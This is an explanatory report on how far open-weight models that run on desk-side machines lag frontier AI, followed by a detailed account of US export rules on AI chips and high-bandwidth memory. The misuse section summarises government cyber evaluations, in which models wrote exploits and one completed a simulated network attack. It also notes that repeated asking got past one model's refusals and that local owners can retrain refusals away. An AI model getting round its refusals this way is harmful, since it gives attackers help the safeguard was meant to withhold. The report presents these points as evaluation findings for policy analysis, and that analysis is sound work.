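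| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 493 GB | two 512 GB Mac Studios |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 600 GB | two 512 GB Mac Studios |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | two 512 GB Mac Studios |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2.4 trillion | 1,440 GB | four 512 GB Mac Studios |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | four 512 GB Mac Studios |

GLM-5.2 and Hy4 Preview leave only 50 or 60 GB free on a 512 GB machine. Stronger compression can let a model run on a machine with less memory. For example, the 3-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash runs on one DGX Spark.

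The smallest model in the table, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, according to Willison. That is one point below GLM-5.2 and the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 28 and 63 times as many parameters. If GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2, a model that runs on one gaming card would be about eight months behind the frontier, well within the range from 2025. The warning about tuning still applies, though, and a model with 27 billion parameters can store far fewer facts than one with 753 billion.

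Limited memory seems to add only a short extra lag for one 512 GB Mac Studio. CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and it fits on one such machine, though Apple had stopped selling them by then. Six weeks later, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which is stronger at hacking tasks but needs four machines. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which also fits on one. Z.ai says the model scored 54 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software flaws, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Government testers had measured 32 percent for Kimi K3. Z.ai and the government testers may have used different settings, but the larger model's lead, at least in this skill, apparently lasted only weeks.

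Four Macs can hold any model in the table, so memory limits don't put their owner further behind the frontier. The strongest candidate for such a cluster is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the same index in October, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison notes that Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by November 4. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) gives the model the same number of layers as Kimi K3, so it is probably about the same size.

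### Why the lag is short

Better training lets people run a more capable model on the same machine. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow initial training on large amounts of text. Alibaba says that Qwen 3.6 27B beat its earlier 397-billion-parameter model on every major coding benchmark, which would mean a fifteenfold cut in memory within one generation.

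Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also helps, and Epoch AI names it as one cause of the short lag. How much ability it transfers is disputed. The White House argued in an April 2026 memorandum that models distilled without permission only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and gives GLM-5.1's hacking skills as a counterexample. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than the best American models. Developers can only distill models they have access to, so companies that restrict their best models also slow distillation.

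The other causes Epoch AI gives are that open-weight developers have scaled up their models about as fast as closed developers have, and that graphics cards have improved. The move from the RTX 4090 to the 5090 alone raised Epoch's limit on model size by over 40 percent. But the memory shortage has since raised the price of a 512 GB Mac Studio from about $19 per gigabyte to $44. Since late 2025, desk-side users have kept up mainly because models have improved.

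### What could make it longer

The largest open-weight models are becoming too large for desk-side machines. Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that the largest Chinese models before Kimi K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters, and that MiniMax was working on one with 2.7 trillion. If the best open-weight models stay that large, the owner of a single Mac will have to wait for smaller models to match them.

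Developers could also stop publishing their weights or publish them later, and each week of delay adds a week to the lag on every desk-side machine. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026 but later decided to release its successor. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety tests. In late November it launched GLM-5.4 without weights and said it would release them after "completing necessary safety hardening", but gave no date.

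Longer reasoning uses more memory and time. Epoch AI found that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold per year, and that some models averaged 20,000 tokens per answer. On its assumptions, the cache for that many tokens would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Newer models have much smaller caches than Epoch AI assumed, so the time may matter more. A machine that generates 30 tokens per second needs 11 minutes for 20,000 tokens. Willison found that Qwen 3.8 27B, despite its high scores, produces far too much reasoning by default.

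GLM-5.4's design could help narrow the gap between desk-side and frontier models. The model is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times for each token, making it deeper without needing more memory for parameters. This suits machines with limited memory, but it also slows them down, because they have to repeat the arithmetic and usually read those layers from memory again on each pass.

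### What the lag means for misuse

AISI describes the lag as a few months of preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before anyone can download similar abilities without the same safeguards. In one case they had about four months. Anthropic's security researchers, quoted by Willison, tested models on writing attacks that take control of a program. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, succeeded in 6 percent of trials. GLM-5.3, which should just about fit on one Mac Studio, succeeded in 4 percent. Earlier models such as Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

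But an average lag can hide large differences between skills. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. AISI also warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other abilities, so they don't show how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

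A model that succeeds in a test may also fail against a real target. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. But the network had no defenders or security tools, the testers had planted a route through it, and the model started with access to the network.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, most of them probably prompt text that the model had already processed. If output made up the same share as in the coding sessions Artificial Analysis recorded, the model would write about 550,000 tokens per attempt. Four Macs running Kimi K3 at an assumed 20 tokens per second would need almost eight hours to write that much, and more than three days for ten attempts. That delay would hardly stop a patient person with one target, but a group attacking thousands of companies would need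 far more hardware.

Safeguards make the practical difference between open-weight and closed models smaller than the difference in their test scores. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but UK AISI and CAISI note that the public versions have them switched on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got around that by asking again a few times. On a privately owned machine, the user can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't monitor the requests, ban the user or withdraw the model. Someone with harmful plans may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is six months behind than from a frontier model that refuses.

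## How US export rules separate consumer chips from data-center chips

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a government that wants to limit its use abroad has to restrict the hardware. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, and its rules contain the most detailed legal line in force between consumer and data-center chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, drew that line in October 2023. It depends on two scores for computing power and on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers.

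The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists restricted goods in numbered entries called ECCNs (export control classification numbers). Entry 3A090 covers chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Listed products can still be exported, but the exporter needs a license for certain destinations unless the sale qualifies for a license exception, a standing permission with conditions.

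### How to calculate the scores

The main score is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processors on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip performs per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Datasheets count this as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. BIS (2025) gives an example in which 300 trillion 16-bit operations and 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second both score 4,800. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score at both lengths.

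Several details determine which speed to use:

- If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.
- The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied, whatever the length of the running total.
- The speed is the theoretical peak, which BIS assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims.
- For chips that can process both sparse and dense tables of numbers, only the dense speed counts.

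The sparse rule matters because advertised speeds are often twice the dense speed. In a sparse table, many numbers are zero, and recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Nvidia advertises the DGX Spark's sparse speed, 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Its dense speed is about 500 trillion, so the Spark scores about 2,000 instead of 4,000.

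The rule on running totals stops Nvidia from lowering a gaming card's score by slowing down its training arithmetic. An RTX 4090 performs 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 32-bit totals, which would give it a score of about 2,640. With 16-bit totals it performs 330.3 trillion, so its score is 330.3 × 16, or 5,285.

The second score is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

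The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised kind used in advanced chips. A maker therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, flat transistors to the package. It could enlarge the advanced die, but that is expensive.

### The thresholds of October 2023

Entry 3A090 covers the most sensitive processors in paragraph 3A090.a, weaker ones in 3A090.b, and high-bandwidth memory in a third paragraph. The table shows how the thresholds and the marketing test combine for exports to China.

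| Score | Designed or marketed for data centers | Neither designed nor marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 3A090.a, license required | 3A090.a, notice to BIS may be enough |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800 and density of 5.92 or more | 3A090.a, license required | not covered |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and density of 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b, notice may be enough | not covered |
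| TPP of 1,600 to 2,400 and density of 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b, notice may be enough | not covered |
| Anything lower | not covered | not covered |

The density thresholds cover small chips that a buyer could combine to match a restricted one. BIS said it wanted to control the chips in 3A090.b because "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use them to train large AI systems. Its main concerns were training and the military uses of the resulting models, such as weapons design and cyberattacks.

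The right-hand column comes from a note that excludes a chip if it scores below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the note should keep the expanded rule from covering more and more non-data-center chips. But the note's limit is fixed, while gaming cards get faster with each generation. The bureau also asked the public how to better exclude chips that raise no concern about large-scale training.

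### License Exception NAC

Chips that score 4,800 or more but aren't for data centers can use License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing). The exception's heading in the 2023 rule refers to "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips), but data-center chips in 3A090.b can use it too.

To use NAC for China, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before shipping. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to decide whether to require a license. If they don't object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship. NAC doesn't override the separate restrictions on sales to military users, so a gaming card for a Chinese military laboratory still needs a license.

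BIS (2024) tightened and clarified the exception in April 2024. The notice must now include the chip's TPP and density, along with a datasheet or other document that shows what the chip was designed for and how the company markets it. The requirement also applies to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. One notice can cover many shipments of the same product to the same customer, up to a stated quantity and value.

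BIS also moved sales that need no notice into a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). ACA covers exports to some other countries and transfers within China. A Chinese dealer can therefore resell an eligible gaming card inside the country without notifying BIS, unless the buyer is subject to another restriction.

### How desk-side machines score

The table applies the formulas to the main desk-side chips, with two data-center chips for comparison. The input column gives each chip's dense operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by bit length. The classes are based on the assumption that only the L40 and the H100 are designed or marketed for data centers.

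| Chip | Input | TPP | Die area, mm² | Density | Class for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, with 24 or 48 GB | 330.3 × 16 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, can use NAC |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 × 16 (calculated) | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | not covered |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, can use NAC |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation | 2,015 × 4 | 8,060 | 750 | 10.7 | 3A090.a, can use NAC |
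| DGX Spark | about 500 × 4 | about 2,000 | no published figure | – | not covered |
| Strix Halo | 59.4 × 16 + 50 × 8 (partly calculated) | about 1,350 | – | – | not covered |
| M5 Ultra | 112 × 16 (estimated) | about 1,800 | no published figure | – | not covered |
| L40 (server) | 181 × 16 | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | 3A090.b, can use NAC |
| H100 (server) | 989 × 16 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, license required |

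The figures for Strix Halo and the M5 Ultra are the least certain. The Strix Halo calculation adds the graphics chip's speed, derived from its core count and clock speed, to the 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second that AMD advertises for the AI processor. It leaves out the main processor, which would add perhaps 130 to the total. Apple publishes no peak speed in operations per second for the M5 Ultra, so the estimate multiplies Exo's figure for the M3 Ultra by the speedup Apple claims. It omits Apple's separate AI processor. The M5 Ultra would reach 4,800 only if this estimate were too low by a factor of about 2.7.

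Memory capacity has no effect on TPP, so the export threshold is a poor guide to which machines can run large models. An RTX 5090 is over the threshold but has only 32 GB of memory, far too little for the leading open-weight models. A Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra and 512 GB can hold GLM-5.2 on its own, but it appears to be well under the threshold. Apple could double the Mac's memory without changing its score, and an RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 GB still scores 5,285.

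The order makes more sense for training, because the RTX 5090 has almost four times the M5 Ultra's TPP and someone building a large training cluster would much rather have the faster chip. The scores fit the concern BIS described in 2023 reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to which machine can run a large model for one person.

Macs could also cross the threshold within a single chip generation. If Apple's next chip repeated the 4.3-fold speedup that Apple claims for the M5 Ultra, it would score about 7,700, and shipments to China would need at least a notice to BIS. The RTX 5080, the gaming card one step below the RTX 5090, scores about 3,600, so a successor would have to be a third faster to cross the threshold.

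### How entry 4A090 treats whole computers

Entry 4A090 covers a computer if it contains a chip that meets the limits in 3A090. It also covers electronic assemblies and components, so it can apply to a finished graphics card as well as a whole PC. The entry originally included only computers with 3A090.a chips. BIS added computers with 3A090.b chips in April 2024, explaining that it had left the paragraph for them empty by mistake.

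According to a BIS note in the 2025 text of the chip entry, 3A090, a chip excluded as a non-data-center product doesn't bring the computer containing it under 4A090. A DGX Spark, a Strix Halo mini-PC and a Mac Studio are therefore outside 4A090 if their chips are outside 3A090, regardless of how much memory they have. A gaming PC with an RTX 5090 is covered by 4A090, but it can use License Exception NAC, as the card can.

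The test applies to each chip separately rather than to a machine's combined score. A workstation with four RTX 4090Ds has a combined TPP of about 18,800, more than an H100, yet none of its chips reaches 4,800. The slow links between the chips make the workstation a poor substitute for an H100 on most large jobs, but it can easily serve four users, each with a copy of a smaller model.

Some computers are listed in other entries because of features such as encryption. The 2022 rule used a general phrase to cover items elsewhere on the list that met the chip or computer limits. Companies objected that the phrase would be burdensome and perhaps impossible for exporters to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and replaced it with specific ".z" paragraphs in nine entries, so that a controlled chip inside an encrypted computer still appears in the computer's classification.

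### When marketing decides the class

For chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, marketing can matter more than computing power. The RTX 4090D needs no license under 3A090 because it is sold as a gaming card. If Nvidia marketed it for data centers, its performance density of 7.7, which is above the 5.92 threshold, would put it in 3A090.a and make it ineligible for License Exception NAC. The L40 server card uses the same type of die and has only about 60 percent of the 4090D's TPP, but it is in 3A090.b.

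Marketing also matters above 4,800. The workstation editions of the RTX PRO 6000 can plausibly use NAC, but the server edition, which uses the same die, needs a license for China. Installing workstation cards in a data center doesn't change how Nvidia designed or marketed them, although BIS could still object to the sale when it receives the notice.

Entry 3A090 doesn't define "designed or marketed". A company's product pages are obvious evidence, and Nvidia's ban on using GeForce drivers in data centers probably helps it argue that its gaming cards are consumer products. That argument is harder to make for the DGX Spark, because Nvidia promotes this desktop computer partly on its similarity to the data-center systems that share the DGX name.

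If BIS decided that the Spark's chip was marketed for data centers, its classification would depend on its die area, which is unpublished. At a TPP of 2,000, an applicable area of 338 square millimeters or less would give a density of at least 5.92 and put the chip in 3A090.a. An area between 338 and 625 square millimeters would put it in 3A090.b, and a larger chip would be outside both paragraphs.

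Marketing matters less for Apple. At an estimated TPP of 1,800, the M5 Ultra would fall under 3A090.b only if its total die area were below about 560 square millimeters, and its four dies probably add up to more than that. If so, Apple could market the same machine for server rooms without bringing it under the rule.

Since 2025, BIS has relied less on labels when a chip leaves the factory. It presumes that an advanced logic chip from a chip factory or packaging company falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The company can overcome this presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorized certifies that the chip's scores fall outside 3A090.a, or if the company shows that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The transistor limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

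A transistor count doesn't separate consumer chips from data-center chips very well, though a factory can check it much more easily than a customer's marketing plans. Apple says the M3 Ultra has 184 billion transistors, and the RTX 4090's chip has about 76 billion. Apple and Nvidia therefore depend on their status as trusted designers. The presumption applies only to factories and packaging companies, so a shop that exports a finished card doesn't have to disprove it.

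BIS (2026) postponed a deadline in this system in April 2026. In November it narrowed the ways factories can overcome the presumption for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Cards made to stay under the line

Nvidia released the RTX 4090D in China in December 2023, two months after BIS announced the new thresholds. The card has 14,592 processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the RTX 4090. At the same clock speed, this reduces the TPP from 5,285 to 4,707, which is 2 percent below the limit. The 24 GB of memory and the memory bandwidth are unchanged, so one person running a language model would hardly notice the difference.

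An ordinary increase in clock speed would use up the margin. At the 2.7 GHz that the rebuilt RTX 4090 held in its teardown test, a 4090D would score about 5,040. This doesn't affect its classification, because BIS bases the score on what the manufacturer claims.

A Chinese workshop can expand a 4090D's memory to 48 GB. The RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card with the same amount of memory, has a TPP of over 5,800 and is subject to the rule.

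Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The RTX 5090D, released in China in early 2025, scores about 4,750 but keeps the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. Because the rule measures arithmetic performance, Nvidia reduced that in both generations and left the memory unchanged.

The data-center equivalent was the H20, which Nvidia also designed for China. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Those scores keep it just outside both paragraphs of 3A090. But it reads its memory at 4 TB per second, faster than an H100, so it was much more useful for running models than you would expect from its TPP.

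In April 2025, the US government closed this gap by letter, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on a particular company without changing the published rule. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Reuters later reported a limit of 1.4 TB per second for memory bandwidth.

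The next China-only cards appear to follow that limit. A second version of the RTX 5090D, released in August 2025, has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB, with a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB per second. Reuters reported a bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second for the RTX Pro 6000D, a cut-down version of the RTX PRO 6000 that uses ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia hasn't published a TPP for the Pro 6000D, and the specifications above aren't enough to calculate one reliably. The Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying the card.

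Through the letters, the US began to limit a property that matters for running models at home as well as in data centers. But each letter binds only the company that receives it, and outsiders have to learn its contents from leaks and financial filings. Someone who checks a product against only the published thresholds could therefore be wrong about whether Nvidia may export it.

### The January 2026 rule

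In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put memory bandwidth into a published standard for reviewing processor exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some license applications for China and Macau. The change applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second.

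The 2026 limits are far above the 4,800 line. The 2023 thresholds determine whether the rules cover a chip, while the 2026 limits determine how BIS treats an application for a chip already covered. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits with that chip in mind.

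The RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 are easily within both limits. The DGX Station isn't, because its graphics chip alone reads about 7 TB per second. This is one of the few cases where the export rules treat the most expensive desk-side machine differently from the cheaper ones.

The bandwidth figure includes all memory chips that feed the processor, whether in its package or elsewhere on the board. A maker therefore can't avoid the limit by replacing high-bandwidth memory with many graphics-memory chips. The rules don't limit memory capacity. The exporter must report how much memory is in the same package as the processor, but a graphics card's memory is on the circuit board, so this requirement doesn't apply to a card with 48 or 96 GB.

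Meeting the limits doesn't guarantee approval. The exporter must show, among other things, that US customers won't face delays and that the total TPP of a product shipped to China or Macau won't exceed half the total it has shipped to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample of each shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

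The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse a license for shipments to China from other countries, so a card assembled in Asia would have to go to the United States before it could benefit. That may be worthwhile for a large order of H200s, but it is awkward for gaming cards. NAC is simpler for those when BIS doesn't object.

### The rules in late 2026

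The original thresholds have outlasted much of the policy around them. In February 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* reprinted entry 3A090 with the same numbers while fixing a drafting error. In the January version, the license table applied a worldwide license requirement to the "entire entry, except 3A090.a", which excluded the chips the requirement was meant to cover.

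That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control advanced chips worldwide. Nvidia objected that the rule would restrict technology already common in gaming PCs. The objection had some basis, because 3A090.a includes gaming cards with a total processing performance above 4,800, although license exceptions would have covered many sales. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that time which parts were still valid.

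BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the worldwide requirement on November 19, 2026. It also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also restricts foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

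Morrison Foerster's list of the November changes includes none to the TPP or density thresholds, so in early December 2026 the line for a chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centers is still a TPP of 4,800. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* excludes a product from NAC only if it is designed or marketed for data centers and is also powerful or dense enough to fall under 3A090.a.

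After the 2022 rule, companies pointed out that they could count a chip's operations in several ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed and introduced total processing performance (TPP), with more precise instructions for calculating it. Two engineers with the same datasheet should now get the same score for a chip. But the rules still require a judgment about marketing, so the engineers could disagree about whether a small computer with a data-center brand name is a consumer product.

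## Export controls on high-bandwidth memory and machines built on LPDDR

The 4,800 threshold applies to how fast a chip calculates. Since December 2024, the same export entry has also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own, because the fastest AI processors need it to get data quickly enough. Among desk-side machines, only the DGX Station contains HBM. The others use LPDDR or GDDR, which the memory rule doesn't cover.

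### How makers build HBM

An HBM stack consists of several memory dies, often 8 or 12, on top of a base die that passes data to the processor. Thousands of copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, run through the dies and connect them. Production has four main steps:

1. The maker etches narrow holes into a wafer of memory dies and fills them with copper.
2. It grinds the wafer thin and etches the back until the ends of the copper show.
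3. It stacks the dies and bonds them so that all the contacts line up.
4. A packaging company mounts the finished stacks right beside the processor, on a piece of silicon with very fine wiring.

The rule that restricts HBM also restricts machines for the first two steps, and its definitions show how precise the work is. One paragraph covers etching machines that cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide and remove more than 7 micrometers of silicon per minute, with a depth that varies by no more than 2 percent across the wafer. At those limits, a hole 50 micrometers deep would be 5 micrometers wide and take about seven minutes.

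Each added layer makes a memory stack more likely to fail, because one bad bond can ruin all the good dies in it. If each layer bonds correctly 95 percent of the time, 66 percent of 8-layer stacks work, but only 54 percent of 12-layer ones.

HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) describes an 8-layer stack made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Each layer has 3,000 vertical connections. The article reports an overall yield, or share of usable output, of 20 percent. Its breakdown is confusingly worded, but it gives yields of 30 percent for making the dies and 70 percent for the later steps, which multiply to 21 percent, close to the overall figure.

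SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, gets about 70 percent, according to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. At 20 percent, CXMT has to start 3.5 times as many chips for each one it can sell. SK Hynix made the first HBM in 2013, so it has had more than a decade of practice. In the second quarter of 2026 it took 50 percent of HBM revenue worldwide, while Samsung took 33 and the American company Micron 18. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

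### What the December 2024 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c, which uses a new measure:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimeters

Paragraph 3A090.c of the US Commerce Control List covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Exporters need a license to send it to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS presumes it will deny the license unless the recipient and its parent company are both headquartered outside those countries. The rule also applies to memory made abroad with US technology, which matters because the two largest producers are South Korean.

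The Bureau of Industry and Security said it limited bandwidth density rather than bandwidth alone because a chip designer could have kept each stack under a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the density threshold. The rule covers any memory chip above that threshold, so a maker can't avoid it by departing from the industry's official HBM standard.

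3A090.c doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Whether the product needs a license then depends on the processor thresholds. A base die that only controls the memory doesn't count as a processor, so adding such a die doesn't exempt a memory stack.

This treatment left a gap at first. Nvidia's H20 carried 96 GB of HBM and fell just outside the processor thresholds, so in early 2025 a Chinese company could buy HBM as part of an H20, even though the same stacks sold separately needed a license that BIS would normally refuse. The letter that BIS sent Nvidia in April 2025 closed this gap.

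The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* permits some sales of memory with a density below 3.3. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of partner countries. Without using a distributor, the exporter must sell the memory to the company that designed the finished chip and ship it to the packaging site. Some packaging sites must send the finished chips back so that the exporter can count the stacks inside. If the number of stacks returned differs from the number shipped by more than 1 percent, the exporter must explain the difference or report it to BIS.

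The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* gives 3.3 GB per second per square millimeter as the limit for exports to China, but that limit applies only to the exception, and the license requirement starts at 2. The article also points out that the stack areas used to calculate this density weren't public. A typical stack of HBM2, introduced in 2016, covers about 92 square millimeters. The original version, at 256 GB per second, has a density of 2.8, and a faster one, at 307, just exceeds 3.3. The exception therefore seems to be for memory that was already several generations old.

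BIS changed other parts of the entry in January and February 2025. In November 2026 it added a control on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. That control doesn't cover HBM sold separately, according to Morrison Foerster, and the rule on chips made abroad still applies worldwide. The density threshold is probably still 2, since neither the firm's list of the main changes nor BIS's summary mentions it.

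### Three kinds of memory under the density test

The table shows the density calculated for one chip or stack of each kind. The HBM3E speed comes from HardverFokusz.hu, and the areas are typical package sizes, which vary somewhat by maker.

| Memory | Width × transfers per second | Bandwidth | Area | Density | Under 3A090.c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stack | 1,024 bits × 9.2 billion | 1,178 GB/s | about 121 mm² | 9.7 | yes |
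| GDDR7 chip, as in an RTX 5090 | 32 bits × 28 billion | 112 GB/s | about 168 mm² | 0.67 | no |
| LPDDR5X chip, 64-bit version | 64 bits × 9.6 billion | 77 GB/s | about 174 mm² | 0.44 | no |

The results don't depend on exact areas. To reach a density of 2, the GDDR7 chip would have to shrink to a third of its area and the LPDDR5X chip to less than a quarter. The HBM3E stack would have to grow almost fivefold to fall below 2.

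Samsung has described a stacked memory for phones, planned for 2028, that could narrow this gap. It would deliver more than 200 GB per second and would come under the rule if a stack took up less than 100 square millimeters, even though its main market would be consumer devices. HBM, meanwhile, is moving further above the threshold. The memory industry's standards body has published HBM4, which raises bandwidth again, according to Semiconductor Digest.

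### How LPDDR machines reach high bandwidth

LPDDR machines make up for slow memory chips with a wide bus. The processor divides the bus into channels, groups of wires that work independently. Consecutive blocks of data go to different channels, so every chip supplies data at the same time when the processor reads a long run of model parameters.

Apple's M5 Ultra reads about 1.2 terabytes per second from memory, which would take sixteen of the LPDDR5X chips in the table. Each chip has 64 data wires, so sixteen have 1,024, the same number as one HBM3E stack, and they run at nearly the same speed. The Mac's memory as a whole has about the same bandwidth as one stack. That memory takes up roughly 23 times the area but holds 512 GB, compared with 24 to 36 GB for the stack.

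Replacing high-bandwidth memory with LPDDR gets harder as bandwidth rises. Matching the 8 terabytes per second of a Blackwell Ultra would take 104 LPDDR5X chips. Their combined area would be about 18,000 square millimeters, equal to a square more than 13 centimeters on a side. The processor would need over 6,600 data wires, each with its own circuit at the processor's edge, where space is limited.

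The next table compares the same three chips on capacity and power. The power figures are based on rough estimates of the energy needed to move one bit: 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in HBM, 7 in GDDR and 5 in LPDDR.

| | HBM3E stack | GDDR7 chip | LPDDR5X chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 24 to 36 GB | 2 to 3 GB | 16 to 32 GB |
| Time to read the whole chip once | 20 to 31 ms | 18 to 27 ms | 210 to 420 ms |
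| Power at full speed | about 38 W | about 6 W | about 3 W |
| Power per 100 GB/s | about 3 W | about 6 W | about 4 W |

At these reading times, a dense model that filled a machine's LPDDR could generate only 2 to 5 tokens per second for one user, so these machines depend on mixture-of-experts models.

At full speed, LPDDR needs less power than GDDR for the same bandwidth, but slightly more than HBM. It saves the most power when idle, so it suits a personal computer that sits unused most of the day better than a server that is always busy.

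In 2025, HBM cost several times as much per gigabyte as LPDDR. The price of ordinary memory has since risen so much that the gap is probably smaller.

### Data-center accelerators without HBM

In 2025, three American companies announced data-center products that use LPDDR or GDDR instead of HBM. All three products are designed for running models rather than training them.

Qualcomm's AI200 card holds 768 GB of LPDDR. Qualcomm planned to start selling it in 2026 and to follow it in 2027 with the AI250, which moves some of the processing closer to the memory. Intel's Crescent Island has 160 GB of LPDDR5X and is meant for ordinary air-cooled servers. At its announcement, Intel expected to give customers samples in the second half of 2026.

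The AI200's capacity would be useful to a company with many customers. GLM-5.3 takes up about 452 GB, so one card could hold it with more than 300 GB to spare. If each token of context needed as much cache as in DeepSeek-V3, the remaining memory could hold the context of well over 100 users with 32,000 tokens each. The speed of their answers would depend on the card's bandwidth, which Qualcomm didn't give in its announcement.

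Nvidia's Rubin CPX, originally planned for the end of 2026, has 128 GB of GDDR7. Nvidia designed it for prefill, which depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth, so expensive HBM would be partly wasted on it. Chips with HBM would then do the decoding.

Nvidia's Rubin CPX is a data-center chip without HBM, so a rule can't identify data-center chips by HBM alone. Nvidia rates it at 30 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, which would give it a total processing performance (TPP) of up to 120,000. Even if the rating assumes sparse matrices and the true score is half that, the chip is far above the processor rule's threshold of 4,800, though the memory rule doesn't cover it.

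### Chinese production of HBM and LPDDR

China depends on imports for HBM but not for LPDDR. BIS targeted this dependence in 2024, when it wrote that China's own advanced AI chips relied on foreign HBM.

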